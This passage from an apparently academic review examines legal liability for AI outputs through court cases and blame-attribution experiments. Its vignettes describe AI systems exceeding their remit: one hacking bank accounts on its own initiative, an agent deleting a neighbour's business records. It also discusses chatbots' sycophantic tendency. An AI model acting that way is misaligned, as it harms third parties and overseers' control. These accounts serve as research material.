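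The court dismissed the claim in December 2025, and the ruling became widely known the following month. It held that the promise did not bind the company because it was not a declaration of intent, the legal term for an expression of will that is meant to have legal effect. The court's four reasons appear in 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a report in Zhejiang province's legal newspaper:

- An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot make a declaration of intent or act as someone else's messenger, agent or representative.
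- The company had not used the model as a tool for forming or conveying an intention of its own.
- Neither common understanding nor business custom gave Liang good reason to trust a randomly generated promise.
- There was no evidence that the company had ever indicated that it would be bound by what the model generated.

The first reason resembles the reason Air Canada lost, but it had the opposite effect. Ruling out the chatbot in *Moffatt* left the airline as the only party that could be responsible, while in the Hangzhou case it meant that nobody had made the promise.

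The other three reasons concern what this company did and what this user could reasonably believe, so a different chatbot's statements might bind the company that deploys it. Suppose a shop has its chatbot approve refunds, and the chatbot tells a customer that it has approved a refund of 200 yuan. The shop would be conveying its own decisions through the chatbot, and customers would have good reason to believe them. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* mentions a harder case, in which an AI system offered a security guard 100,000 yuan to sign his poetry with its company and even proposed a date. The offer sounded more businesslike than the one Liang received, but the company had apparently not given the system the job of making such offers.

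Liang also claimed that the false information had misled him. The court classified the app as a service, so he had to prove that the company was at fault. The company had displayed warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat window. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, a common way to improve accuracy by having the model consult documents before answering. The court found that the company had taken reasonable care. Liang would have lost even if it had not, because he had no proof that he had missed a chance to apply or incurred any costs.

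The court was more demanding about other kinds of content. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explained in 浙江法治报 that a provider is at fault whenever its system generates information the law prohibits, but only has to take reasonable measures to ensure accuracy. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), services in fields such as healthcare, counselling or emotional companionship must meet higher technical standards. The lenient result for a university query may therefore not extend to a companion app used by a distressed teenager.

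### A letter without a decision

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about $1.16 million, including about $335,000 in interest. In November 2014, his accountant asked the office to waive the interest. After telephone conversations with an official named Ian Celantano, Pintarich received a letter in which the office agreed to accept "a lump sum payment of $839,115.43" by 30 January 2015 and called this a "payout figure" that included interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed money from a bank and paid on time. The office later told him that it had issued the letter in error and that he still owed nearly all the interest.

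Celantano had typed some information into a template, and a computer had generated the letter. He did not read it before it went out, and he could not explain how the sentence about interest had got into it. He had meant to give Pintarich time to pay the tax while the office considered the request about interest. He also believed that he had no authority to waive such a large sum, though he did.

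In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges of the Full Federal Court shared Pintarich's reading of the letter as an agreement that the payment would settle the whole debt. But Justices Moshinsky and Derrington ruled against him. They held that a decision to waive interest requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward act expressing it. The letter was the outward act, but neither Celantano nor anyone else had reached the conclusion it expressed. The two judges accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought such a situation was "unlikely to arise very often".

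Justice Kerr dissented because he thought a decision could exist without the mental process that the majority required, though he did not think the software had a mind either. Automated systems were already making decisions in bulk for Australian agencies, with humans involved only if someone asked for a review. He compared the letter to one that a typist gets wrong and the official who dictated it signs without checking. In his view, a court should ask whether the official was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Otherwise, he warned, an agency could disown a letter merely by saying that its official had been thinking something else.

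Kerr's approach is better suited to letters from a computer, because a citizen has only the letter, while the agency has the evidence of what its officials were thinking. The majority's rule could also cause trouble for agencies, because a refusal that a computer issues without human involvement would seem not to be a decision either. A statute can solve this by treating the computer's decision as the agency's, and Kerr noted that Australia's law on business names already did so.

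The strongest counterargument is that the tax statute allows the office to waive this kind of interest only if it is satisfied that certain conditions are met. A mistake with a template is a poor substitute for considering those conditions, especially when public money is at stake. In October 2018 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal because it thought the appeal was too unlikely to succeed (Tax Institute, 2018).

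### Officials who adopted ChatGPT's answers

US government lawyers also tried to separate officials from a computer's output, with less success. In April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, worth over $100 million. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, wanted to end grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). One of them, Justin Fox, entered each grant's description into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer yes or no with a brief explanation.

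According to Sidley's *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense*, the officials neither defined DEI for ChatGPT nor knew how it interpreted the term. ChatGPT found a link to DEI in a museum display about whaling, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and the digitising of old Boston Pops concerts. The government ended 1,057 grants because this process had linked them to DEI.

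When grant holders sued, the government suggested that any discrimination against their viewpoints was ChatGPT's doing. Judge McMahon rejected this in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), holding that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument". Officials had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. There was no evidence that they had meaningfully reviewed the explanations, and the government could not name one grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

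McMahon held that the cancellations violated constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal power to make them. She also rejected a claim by the endowment's then head that he had been "the final decider". DOGE staff had overruled his objections and used his signature, so the decisions were not his even though his name was on the letters.

The ruling contrasts with *Pintarich*, where Celantano's failure to read the letter helped the tax office because it was evidence that he had not decided to waive the interest. The American officials' failure to check ChatGPT's answers counted against them. The cases differ because Celantano never set out to waive anything, whereas Fox and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh set out to end grants related to DEI. Cavanaugh testified that no such grant could stay on the list of grants to keep. McMahon could infer their purpose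 from the question they asked and how they used the answers, without having to show that anyone had thought about each grant.

That reasoning is less useful when software discriminates in a way nobody requested, as the plaintiff in *Mobley v. Workday* alleged of a hiring program. A court would then struggle to find a discriminatory purpose in anyone's instructions.

### Why the same premise leads to different results

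The legal claims partly explain the difference between these cases. Moffatt complained of wrong information, and a company can misinform a customer without meaning to. Liang's claim to the 100,000 yuan and Pintarich's appeal both depended on acts that the law defined by what somebody intended or concluded. If Moffatt had argued that the chatbot changed the terms of the ticket, Rivers would have had to ask whether Air Canada had agreed to the change. The airline's standard conditions, which it never produced, would then have mattered more.

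But a promise can be binding even if nobody meant it. Courts in common law countries usually ask what a reasonable person would have understood from the other side's words and conduct. In *Quoine v. B2C2*, for instance, the trades were binding although nobody at either firm knew of them when the programs made them. The Hangzhou court left some room for this approach by considering whether Liang could reasonably trust the promise.

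Reliance explains fairly well why *Moffatt* and the Hangzhou case came out differently. A 90-day deadline for refunds is a plausible policy, and an airline's chatbot is an obvious place to ask about it. An app's offer of 100,000 yuan during an argument is much less believable. Yet Pintarich relied on the tax office's letter more heavily than the claimants in those cases relied on what they were told, and he had good reason to. He lost because he had asked the court to find that the office had already made a decision, and his reliance on the letter could not create one.

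Pintarich might have done better by arguing that the letter and his payment formed a contract, or by relying on estoppel, a rule that can stop people going back on a statement that someone else has acted on. His lawyers raised both arguments only after the appeal judges asked about them. The judges held that this was too late, because the tax office might have brought different evidence if it had known of these arguments at trial. Kerr thought the arguments had some potential merit. The case is therefore poor evidence that people can never hold an agency to a letter its computer wrote.

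Two courts gave conflicting descriptions of how much control companies have over similar technology. The Hangzhou court thought that providers could not sufficiently foresee or control what a model generates, while the Munich court stressed that Google controlled its algorithms. Both descriptions are accurate, because a company does not choose each answer but does choose whether to offer a system, which subjects it covers and what warnings it carries.

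It seems fair to hold a company to the first kind of control when its chatbot covers only its own business. An airline can test its chatbot against its own fare rules, but no company can check in advance everything a general-purpose chatbot might say about every university. But Google's overviews cover just as many subjects, so this difference in scope cannot explain the Munich ruling. The court relied on Google's choice to add a feature users did not need and to present it as a complete answer with no visible warning.

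The last difference is whether the organisation had authorised the system to make commitments on its behalf. This did not matter in *Moffatt* or the Hamm case, because a statement about fares or qualifications can mislead people even if the speaker has no power to make deals. It was central in the Hangzhou case, where the company had not given its app that authority. A company that connects an AI agent to its booking or payment system will find it harder to deny that it authorised the agent, since it has given the agent the means to make commitments.

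### Fault when a chatbot defames someone

Defamation usually harms someone other than the person who reads the false statement. In 2023, a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT's response included the false claim that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been defrauding the foundation and embezzling its funds. Walters sued OpenAI, and Judge Tracie Cason of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled against him on 19 May 2025, as the ABA Journal reported.

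Cason first held the statement was not defamatory, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings, knew ChatGPT sometimes made things up, and found within 90 minutes that it had done so here. Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, points out that if such warnings are enough to defeat a claim, nobody can win such a case. The Munich court refused to make users responsible for checking, but the overview in that case had no visible warning, so the two rulings may be compatible. Even so, a warning does little for the person the chatbot describes, who cannot make sure the next reader is as careful as Riehl.

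Cason also found no fault on OpenAI's part. Walters had argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing it would invent things. She replied that accepting this argument would amount to strict liability. Walters had also offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently.

Because Walters was a public figure, American law required him to prove "actual malice" rather than just negligence. This means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Cason relied on OpenAI's expert, who said the company led the industry in its efforts to reduce errors. Walters did not try to rebut this evidence.

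Actual malice normally concerns a particular statement. If OpenAI's employees did not know what ChatGPT had written about Walters, they could not have known it was false, and the company's general efforts to reduce errors were irrelevant. By considering those efforts, Cason seems to have asked whether OpenAI was reckless about false statements in general. That approach helped OpenAI, but it could hurt a developer that had made little effort to reduce them.

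Goldman reads the order as implying that steps against hallucination always rule out actual malice. This would be a bad rule for a company that learned of a specific falsehood and let its chatbot keep repeating it, because someone at the company would then know the statement was false. Walters never asked OpenAI for a correction, which also prevented him from recovering punitive damages under Georgia law, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025).

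The standard of care is a more lasting problem. Goldman notes that OpenAI is large enough to practically set the industry's standard, so it will probably always meet it. The Hangzhou court also measured care by the industry's usual methods. If every developer tolerates the same rate of error, that test gives none of them a reason to improve. Walters's case is not a strong precedent on any of these points, though, because he admitted that ChatGPT's statement had done him no harm.

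### Whether people think a machine can lie

None of these claims required proof that a machine had lied. On a common definition, lying means saying something you believe to be false in order to deceive, so a system without beliefs or aims cannot lie. Ordinary people still seem willing to say that a machine can. In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) compared how people judged a human and a robot that engaged in deception. Kneer preregistered the experiment, recording its plan in advance.

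Participants were as willing to call the robot's statement a lie as the human's, and they blamed them equally. In Stuart and Kneer's fertiliser experiment, however, participants blamed the robot somewhat less than the human. People may find it easier to hold a machine responsible for deceiving someone than for polluting groundwater, but the studies differ in too many ways to settle this.

The study was about lies, but most disputes over chatbots are about errors. It does not show that people would say a chatbot lied if it invented a university campus. They might be more likely to say so if the chatbot insisted the campus existed after being corrected, because a person who did that would seem dishonest.

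A juror's belief that a chatbot lied should make no difference to a claim of negligent misrepresentation, since carelessness is enough. It could do more harm in a defamation case like Walters's. A juror who thinks that ChatGPT lied has found something close to actual malice in the chatbot, but the legal question is whether OpenAI acted with actual malice.

Judges can slip into similar language. McMahon, who treated ChatGPT as an instrument, also wrote that it may have "inferred" that Fox and Cavanaugh wanted reasons to end grants. In a passage that the Authors Guild quoted, she suggested that it supplied them "simply in order to satisfy the user's perceived demand". Her suspicion is reasonable even if ChatGPT had no motive. Developers train chatbots partly on which answers people prefer, and this can make chatbots tend to agree with whatever the user seems to assume. An official who asks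 whether a grant relates "at all" to a broad, undefined category should expect a yes very often.

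## Choosing the cause when people and an AI both contributed

Even when a company is responsible for what its AI system did, a claimant must normally show that the system's actions caused the harm. That can be difficult when several people and a machine contributed, as in *Benavides*, where George McGee was reaching for his phone while Autopilot steered.

### Factual cause and foreseeability

Courts usually begin with factual cause, asking whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, describe factual cause as a requirement for liability. In a civil case, the claimant has to show that the harm probably would not have happened without that conduct. Tesla could use this test to argue that Autopilot did not cause McGee's crash, because the plaintiffs' experts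 accepted that he might have crashed without it.

The test counts far too many things as causes. McGee would not have crashed if he had stayed at home that day, or if nobody had invented the mobile phone. The test can also exclude a cause that matters. If two people each start a fire large enough to burn down a house, neither fire passes the test, because the other would have burned the house down anyway. Courts make an exception for such cases and can hold both people responsible.

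Courts also use foreseeability to narrow the list of possible causes. A negligent defendant is generally liable only for the kind of harm that a reasonable person in its position would have foreseen, though it need not have foreseen the details. Under a related rule, another person's free and deliberate act can relieve an earlier wrongdoer of liability, unless that act was itself foreseeable. For example, if a garage leaves a customer's car unlocked and a thief drives it into a pedestrian, a court may hold only the thief responsible. This rule could matter a great deal for AI agents, because a juror may liken an agent's unexpected action to the thief's.

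None of these rules requires a single cause, and several parties can be liable for the same injury. But words like "reasonable" and "foreseeable" leave room for judgement, and people tend to pick out one or two contributors as the cause and treat the rest as background, which psychologists call cause selection. Carro and Lagnado cite legal scholars, including H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who think courts often rely on the same common sense to decide causation.

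### What makes one cause stand out

When people judge who caused a harm, they consider how close each person was to it. If one man tells another to commit a burglary, people tend to see the man who breaks in as more of a cause than the man who sent him. They also look for someone who broke a norm. According to research by Kevin Reuter and colleagues, which Carro and Lagnado review, closeness makes almost no difference when the earlier person broke a norm and the later one did not.

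Hart and Honoré observed that people also prefer to name a free and deliberate human act, rather than a natural event, as the cause. If someone sets fire to dry grass and the wind carries the flames to a barn, most people would name the person as the cause, not the wind. Experiments have since confirmed this preference. Lagnado and Shelley Channon found that people also rate an act as more of a cause, and more blameworthy, if it was intentional or its result was foreseeable.

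When an AI agent does harm, its action is usually the last step before the injury, and may be one that would be a crime if a person did it. The parties may disagree about whether the agent is more like a person who lights a fire or the wind that spreads it.

### The bank-hacking experiments

Carro and Lagnado ran five vignette studies with volunteers in Britain and the United States. In the first, 50 people read about Henry Brown, who asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly" without mentioning crime. The system works out for itself that hacking bank accounts is the most efficient method, and a bank and its customers lose millions of dollars. Participants rated Henry and the AI separately on scales from 0 to 100.

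Participants gave the AI an average blame rating of 78.4 and Henry 45. They also rated the AI as more of a cause, by 80.4 to 42.2, and better able to foresee the outcome. Their answers about Henry varied widely, so his average does not mean that most people thought him moderately to blame.

Participants also estimated how likely the losses would have been without each contribution, which is close to the but-for question. Their estimates averaged 16.1 without the AI's contribution and 38.3 without Henry's. Both are below 50, so on these averages the losses would probably not have happened if either contribution had been missing. Both the AI and Henry therefore meet the but-for test, and participants must have had other reasons for rating the AI as nearly twice as much of a cause. When they explained their answers, they most often mentioned intent and foreseeability, followed by autonomy and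 the breaking of norms.

The second study varied how much the AI decided. When Henry told it to make money by breaking into accounts at the bank, more of the blame shifted from the AI to Henry, with ratings of 47.4 for the AI and 86.7 for Henry. In another version, Henry only told the AI about his political ideas and his wish to fund a campaign, and the AI hacked the accounts on its own initiative to gain influence over society. Blame was then 73.2 for the AI and 49.4 for Henry, almost the same as when Henry had asked only for money.

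Carro and Lagnado think the reversal reflects autonomy, because people hold a human responsible for a system that merely carries out instructions. That is plausible, but only the story in which Henry ordered the hacking called him "a malicious user", and some of the extra blame may be a response to that description. The version about his campaign is also a problem for their explanation, since giving the AI more autonomy did not reduce Henry's blame any further. In that version he only talked about his plans, and a court would struggle to find fault in that.

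In the third study, the human and the AI swapped roles. The table gives average blame from the second and third studies, rounded to whole numbers.

| What happened in the story | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, AI does it | 87 | 47 |
| Human asks for money, AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI decides to raise money and hacks | 49 | 73 |
| AI orders the hacking, human does it | 87 | 57 |
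| AI asks for money, human decides to hack | 94 | 26 |

A human always received more blame than an AI in the same role, by 20 to 40 points. The gap was largest for following an order to hack the bank. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think a human is free to refuse such an order and an AI is not. That makes sense for a simple program, but developers now train many AI systems to refuse criminal requests. If a system complies anyway, an obvious question for a court is what precautions its developer took. The gap may not appear in other settings. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* found no significant overall difference in how much responsibility people gave a human, robot or computer partner.

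### Adding a developer and taking the AI apart

The fourth study added the company that developed the AI. In the version where Henry ordered the hacking, the developer had found in testing that the system could attack banks but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the version where he only asked for money, the developer had not done the security tests.

Participants considered the developer an important cause in both versions, although its actions were far removed from the harm. When Henry ordered the hacking, they rated the developer about as much of a cause as Henry and better able to foresee the outcome. When he only asked for money, they rated the developer about as much of a cause as the AI. Carro and Lagnado take this as evidence against a responsibility gap, in which nobody is answerable for what an autonomous system does.

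Participants judged the developer similarly whether it had ignored its test results or had never done the tests. That difference could be crucial in court, because releasing a system after learning of a danger looks like the conscious disregard that can justify punitive damages, whereas failing to test for the danger may be only negligence. An adjudicator who asks only how much the developer "caused" the harm could miss the distinction.

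Adding the developer had little effect on judgements of the AI, but it lowered Henry's ratings, most clearly when he had only asked for money. His blame fell even though he had left the system unsupervised in the new story, which if anything should have raised it. A defendant in Henry's position would therefore have good reason to draw a jury's attention to the developer. This is fair if the developer's conduct shows that the defendant had less control than he seemed to, but not if it shows only that someone else was careless too, since that doesn't change how careful the defendant was.

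The fifth study split the AI into a language model, which interpreted Henry's request and planned the hacking, and an "agentic tool", which carried out the plan. When Henry had only asked for money, participants gave the tool 79 for blame, the model 70 and Henry 28. Henry had received 50 when the story described a single AI system, although he did the same thing in both stories.

The law doesn't make a user less responsible just because an engineer can divide the system into more parts. Participants were also probably wrong to blame the tool more than the model, at least if their judgments are applied to real systems. In a typical AI agent, the model determines the steps, so it affects the outcome more than the tool does, even though the tool is closer to the harm. The distinction could affect who pays, because the model and the tool often come from different companies.

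These comparisons are less reliable than the ones within each study because Carro and Lagnado did not randomly assign people to the original and later stories. They compared volunteers from the second study, who were about 38 years old on average, with new volunteers in the third, fourth and fifth, who were about 45. Age may have had no effect, but differences between the groups could explain some of the fall in Henry's blame.

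### Crashes with one driver and with two

Two studies of automated cars, both co-written by Edmond Awad, seem to conflict on whether people blame the human or the machine more. Awad, Levine, Bonnefon and their co-authors (2020) found that people blame a human driver more than a machine when both make a mistake. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado found in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021) that people blame a machine more than a human for the same mistake.

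In the 2020 experiments, participants rated both drivers in cases where a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. The primary driver did the driving, and the secondary driver watched and could step in. Either could be a human or a machine. When the secondary driver swerved needlessly into the pedestrian, people put most of the blame on that driver, whether human or machine. When the primary driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to step in, they blamed the human more than the machine. In the first study, which had 786 participants, the difference was about 17 points on a 100-point scale.

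People seemed to judge the machine less harshly when the other driver was human. The average rating for the machines was 68 when both drivers were machines, 57 when a machine drove and a human supervised, and 53 when a human drove and a machine supervised, although the machine's mistake was the same.

Awad and colleagues warn that juries will be biased towards clearing manufacturers in such cases, and that national safety rules may have to compensate. Their best sample gives less reason for concern. 2,000 people chosen to represent the US population read about the crash as a news story and rated the human less than 3 points higher than the machine. The machine still averaged about 66 points out of 100, so participants hardly cleared it. The *Benavides* jury assigned McGee twice Tesla's share of responsibility, but he had also been pressing the accelerator, so the verdict is poor evidence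 of a bias.

Franklin and colleagues described cars with one driver. Each participant read several stories about mistakes, in which the drivers were either all human or all machines. Participants in both studies (198 people in the first and 317 in the second) blamed machines slightly more overall, though in the second study the difference was unclear for simple situations. They blamed both kinds of driver less when the situation was difficult.

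The researchers considered several explanations for the result and could not rule out one, that people demand more of machines than of humans. Participants who trusted automated cars more also blamed them slightly more, which weakly supports this explanation. Participants thought a mistake was more likely with a machine at the wheel, so disappointment in a driver they expected to be better does not explain the result. Shared responsibility does not explain it either, because the blame for a machine's mistake can be shared with its designers and manufacturer, which should have lowered the machine's rating.

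Most of the apparent conflict comes from differences in the studies' designs. Awad and colleagues asked people to judge a human and a machine involved in the same crash, which is more like a trial over a car with a supervising driver. A participant could think the machine had performed badly and still find the human, whose job was to drive or supervise, more at fault. Franklin and colleagues asked how bad a mistake was when there was only one driver to judge, which is more like a trial over a driverless taxi.

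Later research on driverless cars mostly fits this explanation. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Rachlinski and Wistrich described an accident to 967 American trial judges, varying only whether the car was self-driving or driven by a person. Some judges decided fault and others decided damages. They assigned more fault to the self-driving car than to the human driver, and awarded more compensation for the same injury when a self-driving car had caused it. The second result is harder to defend, because compensation is supposed to depend on the victim's loss. It also suggests that whatever leads the public to treat machines more harshly affects judges too.

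*Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, a study of 396 people, found that they blamed the user of a fully automated car very little, and its manufacturer and the government a great deal. But a car's level of automation does not fully explain whom people blame. In *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, the Society for Risk Analysis reported a study of partly automated cars supervised by a human. Participants were more likely to blame the automation and the manufacturer than the driver, the opposite of what Awad and colleagues found. The evidence therefore does not show that jurors always favour one side in these cases.

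### Whether blaming a machine spares the company

Jurors who blame an AI system may blame the company behind it less. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) tested this in three studies, using stories based on real incidents. In one story, an algorithm put high-status staff ahead of others for Covid-19 vaccines. In another, photo software labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas.

In the first study, 180 people rated how much of a mind the AI in each story had, for example whether it could plan or feel emotions. They then divided 100 per cent of the responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. For each extra point on the seven-point scale for mind, the AI's share rose by about 4 percentage points and the company's fell by about 3. This was only a correlation, so people already inclined to blame the AI may have been more willing to see a mind in it.

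In the second study, an experiment, some participants read that the AI was a tall 30-year-old man who liked coffee and had a dog, while others read only that it was an AI. The description led people to see more of a mind in the AI and to blame it more, but they did not blame the company any less. This time participants rated each party's blame on a separate seven-point scale, so they could blame the AI more without blaming anyone else less.

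Joo went back to shares of 100 per cent for the third study, in which an AI showed a violent cartoon to a three-year-old. The 101 participants gave the AI a larger share and the company a smaller one when the AI was called Tony and enjoyed playing the guitar. The evidence is weak because both results only just reached significance in one-tailed tests, which look for an effect in only one direction. Neither result would have been significant in the more usual two-tailed test.

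The company's share fell only when the total was fixed, so that a larger share for the AI meant a smaller one for somebody else. The method of measurement may therefore have produced much of the effect. Verdict forms that divide fault into percentages also have a fixed total, and *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) tests where the AI's share goes when people can no longer assign any fault to the AI. Joo also found that the company received more blame than the AI even when the AI had a name and a hobby. The data are from early 2022, before ChatGPT made talking to a machine an everyday experience.

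Experiments on accidents with robots also used separate scales and found no shift in blame. In *Hazardous machinery* (2024), Dawtry and Callan changed only what the machine was called. In one of their 24 accidents, a metal rod that a machine was moving along a car production line went through a worker's shoulder. Participants read that the machine was either "an autonomous fabrication robot" or "a fabrication machine".

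The 145 participants in the first study blamed the "robot" about 0.3 points more than the "machine" on a seven-point scale. They thought the robot had more capacity to plan and control itself, which seemed to account for much of the difference in blame. But they blamed the manager responsible for safety just as much in either case. A later study gave 282 people a story in which a military robot was involved in a girl's death during a raid. Participants blamed the robot more if it had more sophisticated abilities, but this made no significant difference to how much they blamed the commanding officer or the technician who operated the robot.

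The machine's name has a small effect, but it should not influence a court at all. A judge could easily address this by asking both sides to use a neutral name for the machine and to describe what it could do. The military study is different, because a robot's real abilities are relevant to whether its operators should have supervised it more closely.

Longin, Bahrami and Deroy found in *Intelligence brings responsibility* (2023) that drivers may benefit from such a description even if companies do not. Participants read stories in which a system warned a driver by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. When the driver crashed, they rated an AI warning system as more responsible if it had been switched on, and the driver as less responsible by 28 points on a 200-point scale. They did not rate a warning system without AI as more responsible when it was switched on. Participants called both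 systems tools.

The researchers conclude that people share responsibility with an AI tool but not with an ordinary one. The evidence for this is good for the machine's share but weaker for the driver's, because the driver's rating also fell by 17 points when the ordinary system was on. The researchers did not count this drop as significant, but that experiment had only half as many participants, so the lack of significance does not show that AI reduces a driver's responsibility more than other technology does.

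### Who had control, and when

Mark Alicke's culpable control model can help sort these findings. It separates whether people chose their actions freely and on purpose, how directly those actions caused the harm, and whether they wanted or expected the harm. Directness should usually count least in court, because a manufacturer is nearly always several steps away from an injury, and product liability would be of little use if that distance were a defence.

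On this view, participants were right to treat Henry's order to hack a bank very differently from his vague request for money, because the order showed what he wanted. They were also right to think a distant developer could foresee trouble. Carro and Lagnado point out that participants may have meant that the developer should have expected some kind of harm, not this particular theft. That reading is close to the legal test of foreseeability.

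It would be a more serious mistake to treat the AI's decision to hack the bank like the thief's decision to steal the unlocked car. The rule about later acts exists partly because the law can hold the thief responsible instead, whereas an AI system cannot take over anyone's liability. Its unexpected behaviour may still help a defendant, but only as evidence that nobody could reasonably have foreseen this kind of harm. A developer could hardly argue that if it had already found in testing that its system could attack banks.

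People can also misjudge human control. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) described a car that had driven itself without trouble for a long time and then suddenly told the driver to take over. The driver failed to do so and crashed. Depending on the version, the driver had been paying attention, daydreaming, or looking for a podcast or reading the news on the car's screen.

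The participants held the driver far more responsible than the car or its manufacturer. They understood that a distracted driver was less able to prevent the crash, but this did not lead them to shift any responsibility to the manufacturer. It also made no significant difference whether the driver had chosen to do something else or had daydreamed. Many participants reasoned that the driver had agreed to supervise the car and had failed to do so.

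Beckers and colleagues consider this unreasonable, because research has repeatedly found that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs their help. They are right about the daydreaming driver, but their argument is weaker for the driver who was reading the news. That driver freely chose to do something that left them unable to react in time, and the law often holds people responsible for such choices. A drunk driver, for example, cannot use slow reactions as an excuse. McGee's decision to reach for his phone is similar.

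A person can also be at fault for using a system even if they had no control over it at the time. In *Not in Control, but Liable?*, Zhai found that people in China and South Korea held users of fully driverless cars responsible for accidents because they expected users to foresee the possible consequences of using such a car, not because they thought users had more control over the driving. Holding a user responsible could be fair if they had ignored a warning that the car was faulty, but it would be harsh if they had only ordered a driverless taxi, since a passenger knows much less about the risks than the company that runs it.

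An adjudicator may find it helpful to ask when each party could have prevented the harm. In the story by Beckers and colleagues, the driver had a few seconds at most after the car signalled that it needed help. The manufacturer could have acted at any time while designing the car, by making it warn the driver earlier, check whether the driver was paying attention, or slow down if nobody responded.

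## Dividing fault when the AI cannot be liable

When several parties are at fault for one injury, an American jury often has to assign each of them a percentage of the blame, adding up to 100. Lawyers call this apportionment. The verdict form can list the victim, the user and the deployer, but not the AI system, because it is not a legal person. A juror who thinks the AI was 15 per cent to blame has to assign that share to someone else, and the choice can change how much the victim receives.

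### How percentages become money

Suppose a victim loses $100,000, and a jury finds the victim 10 per cent at fault, the deployer 20 per cent and the user 70 per cent. US states have different rules about how much the victim can recover and from whom.

Under comparative negligence, the court reduces the damages by the victim's share of the fault, so a victim who is 10 per cent at fault for a $100,000 loss is entitled to $90,000. Under contributory negligence, which only a few states still use, a victim with any fault at all gets nothing. Most states have a compromise, in which damages are reduced until the victim's fault reaches a set limit and are then barred entirely. With a 50 per cent bar, for example, a victim who is 49 per cent at fault for the same loss can recover $51,000, but one who is 50 per cent at fault gets nothing.

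States also differ on what each defendant owes. Under several liability, a defendant pays only its own share, which here means $20,000 for the deployer and $70,000 for the user. If the user has no money, the victim collects only $20,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole $90,000 from either defendant, so the deployer may have to pay the user's share as well. Some states apply joint and several liability only to a defendant whose share of the fault reaches a threshold, such as 51 per cent.

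The deployer is often the only defendant that can afford to pay. Its share of fault therefore matters most under several liability, where each defendant owes only its own share and the victim cannot recover the rest from a user who has no money.

### Asking people to take the AI off the list

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied where people put the AI's share of the fault. They recruited 199 Americans online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and trained them to recognise legal fault. An act counted as fault if it was careless and met the but-for and foreseeability tests. Each participant then acted as a mock juror in two of four cases. In each case, the victim lost $100,000 and sued both the user and the company that had developed and deployed the AI.

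- A fan made fake recordings of an influencer pleading for rescue from kidnappers, one with an AI tool and the rest with older software. A scammer played one of them to her husband, who paid without phoning her.
- A man gave a friend a chatbot's diet plan and added his own advice to fast. The friend had a kidney condition, ignored the chatbot's warning to see a doctor, and ended up in hospital.
- An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to a chatbot. The company trained its model on the upload, other users extracted long passages, and the publisher cancelled the book deal.
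- A restaurant owner gave an AI system the password to a server he shared with a neighbour and told it to fix his slow website. It deleted the neighbour's business records to free up space. The neighbour had ignored two emails recommending backups.

In the experiment, participants first divided fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. The researchers then told them that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and asked them to divide it again among the other three. Finally, participants learned some of the apportionment rules and divided fault a third time, while an on-screen calculator converted their percentages into dollars.

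Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36.3 per cent) gave the AI some fault in at least one. Participants gave it some fault in nearly 40 per cent of answers about the novel and the deleted records, but in only 16 per cent of those about the kidnapping and 10 per cent of those about the diet. One participant gave the AI 65 per cent of the fault for the deleted records because it had not checked with anyone first. Another gave it 35 per cent but reasoned that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it to, which comes close to saying that the AI's share belonged to the deployer.

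People who saw more of a mind in AI assigned it hardly more of the fault. The AI's share of fault had a correlation of 0.12 with how far participants thought AI systems could plan and control themselves, and 0.11 with how far they thought the systems could feel pain and pleasure. Neither correlation was statistically distinguishable from zero. Joo found that people gave an AI a larger share when it had a name and a hobby, but the two findings are compatible because Nguyen and colleagues asked about the AI systems participants used in daily life, not the ones in the stories. Their result suggests that a lawyer could not identify the jurors likely to blame an AI by asking how human they find their own chatbot.

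### Where the AI's share went

Participants assigned some fault to the AI in 97 answers. Nguyen and colleagues say blame "leaks" when it moves from the AI to the victim or the user, and they measure this in two ways.

Absolute leakage assumes that the deployer should take over the AI's entire share, so any increase for the victim or the user counts. If V₁ and U₁ are their percentages before the AI comes off the list, and V₂ and U₂ their percentages afterwards, then:

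absolute leakage = (V₂ − V₁) + (U₂ − U₁)

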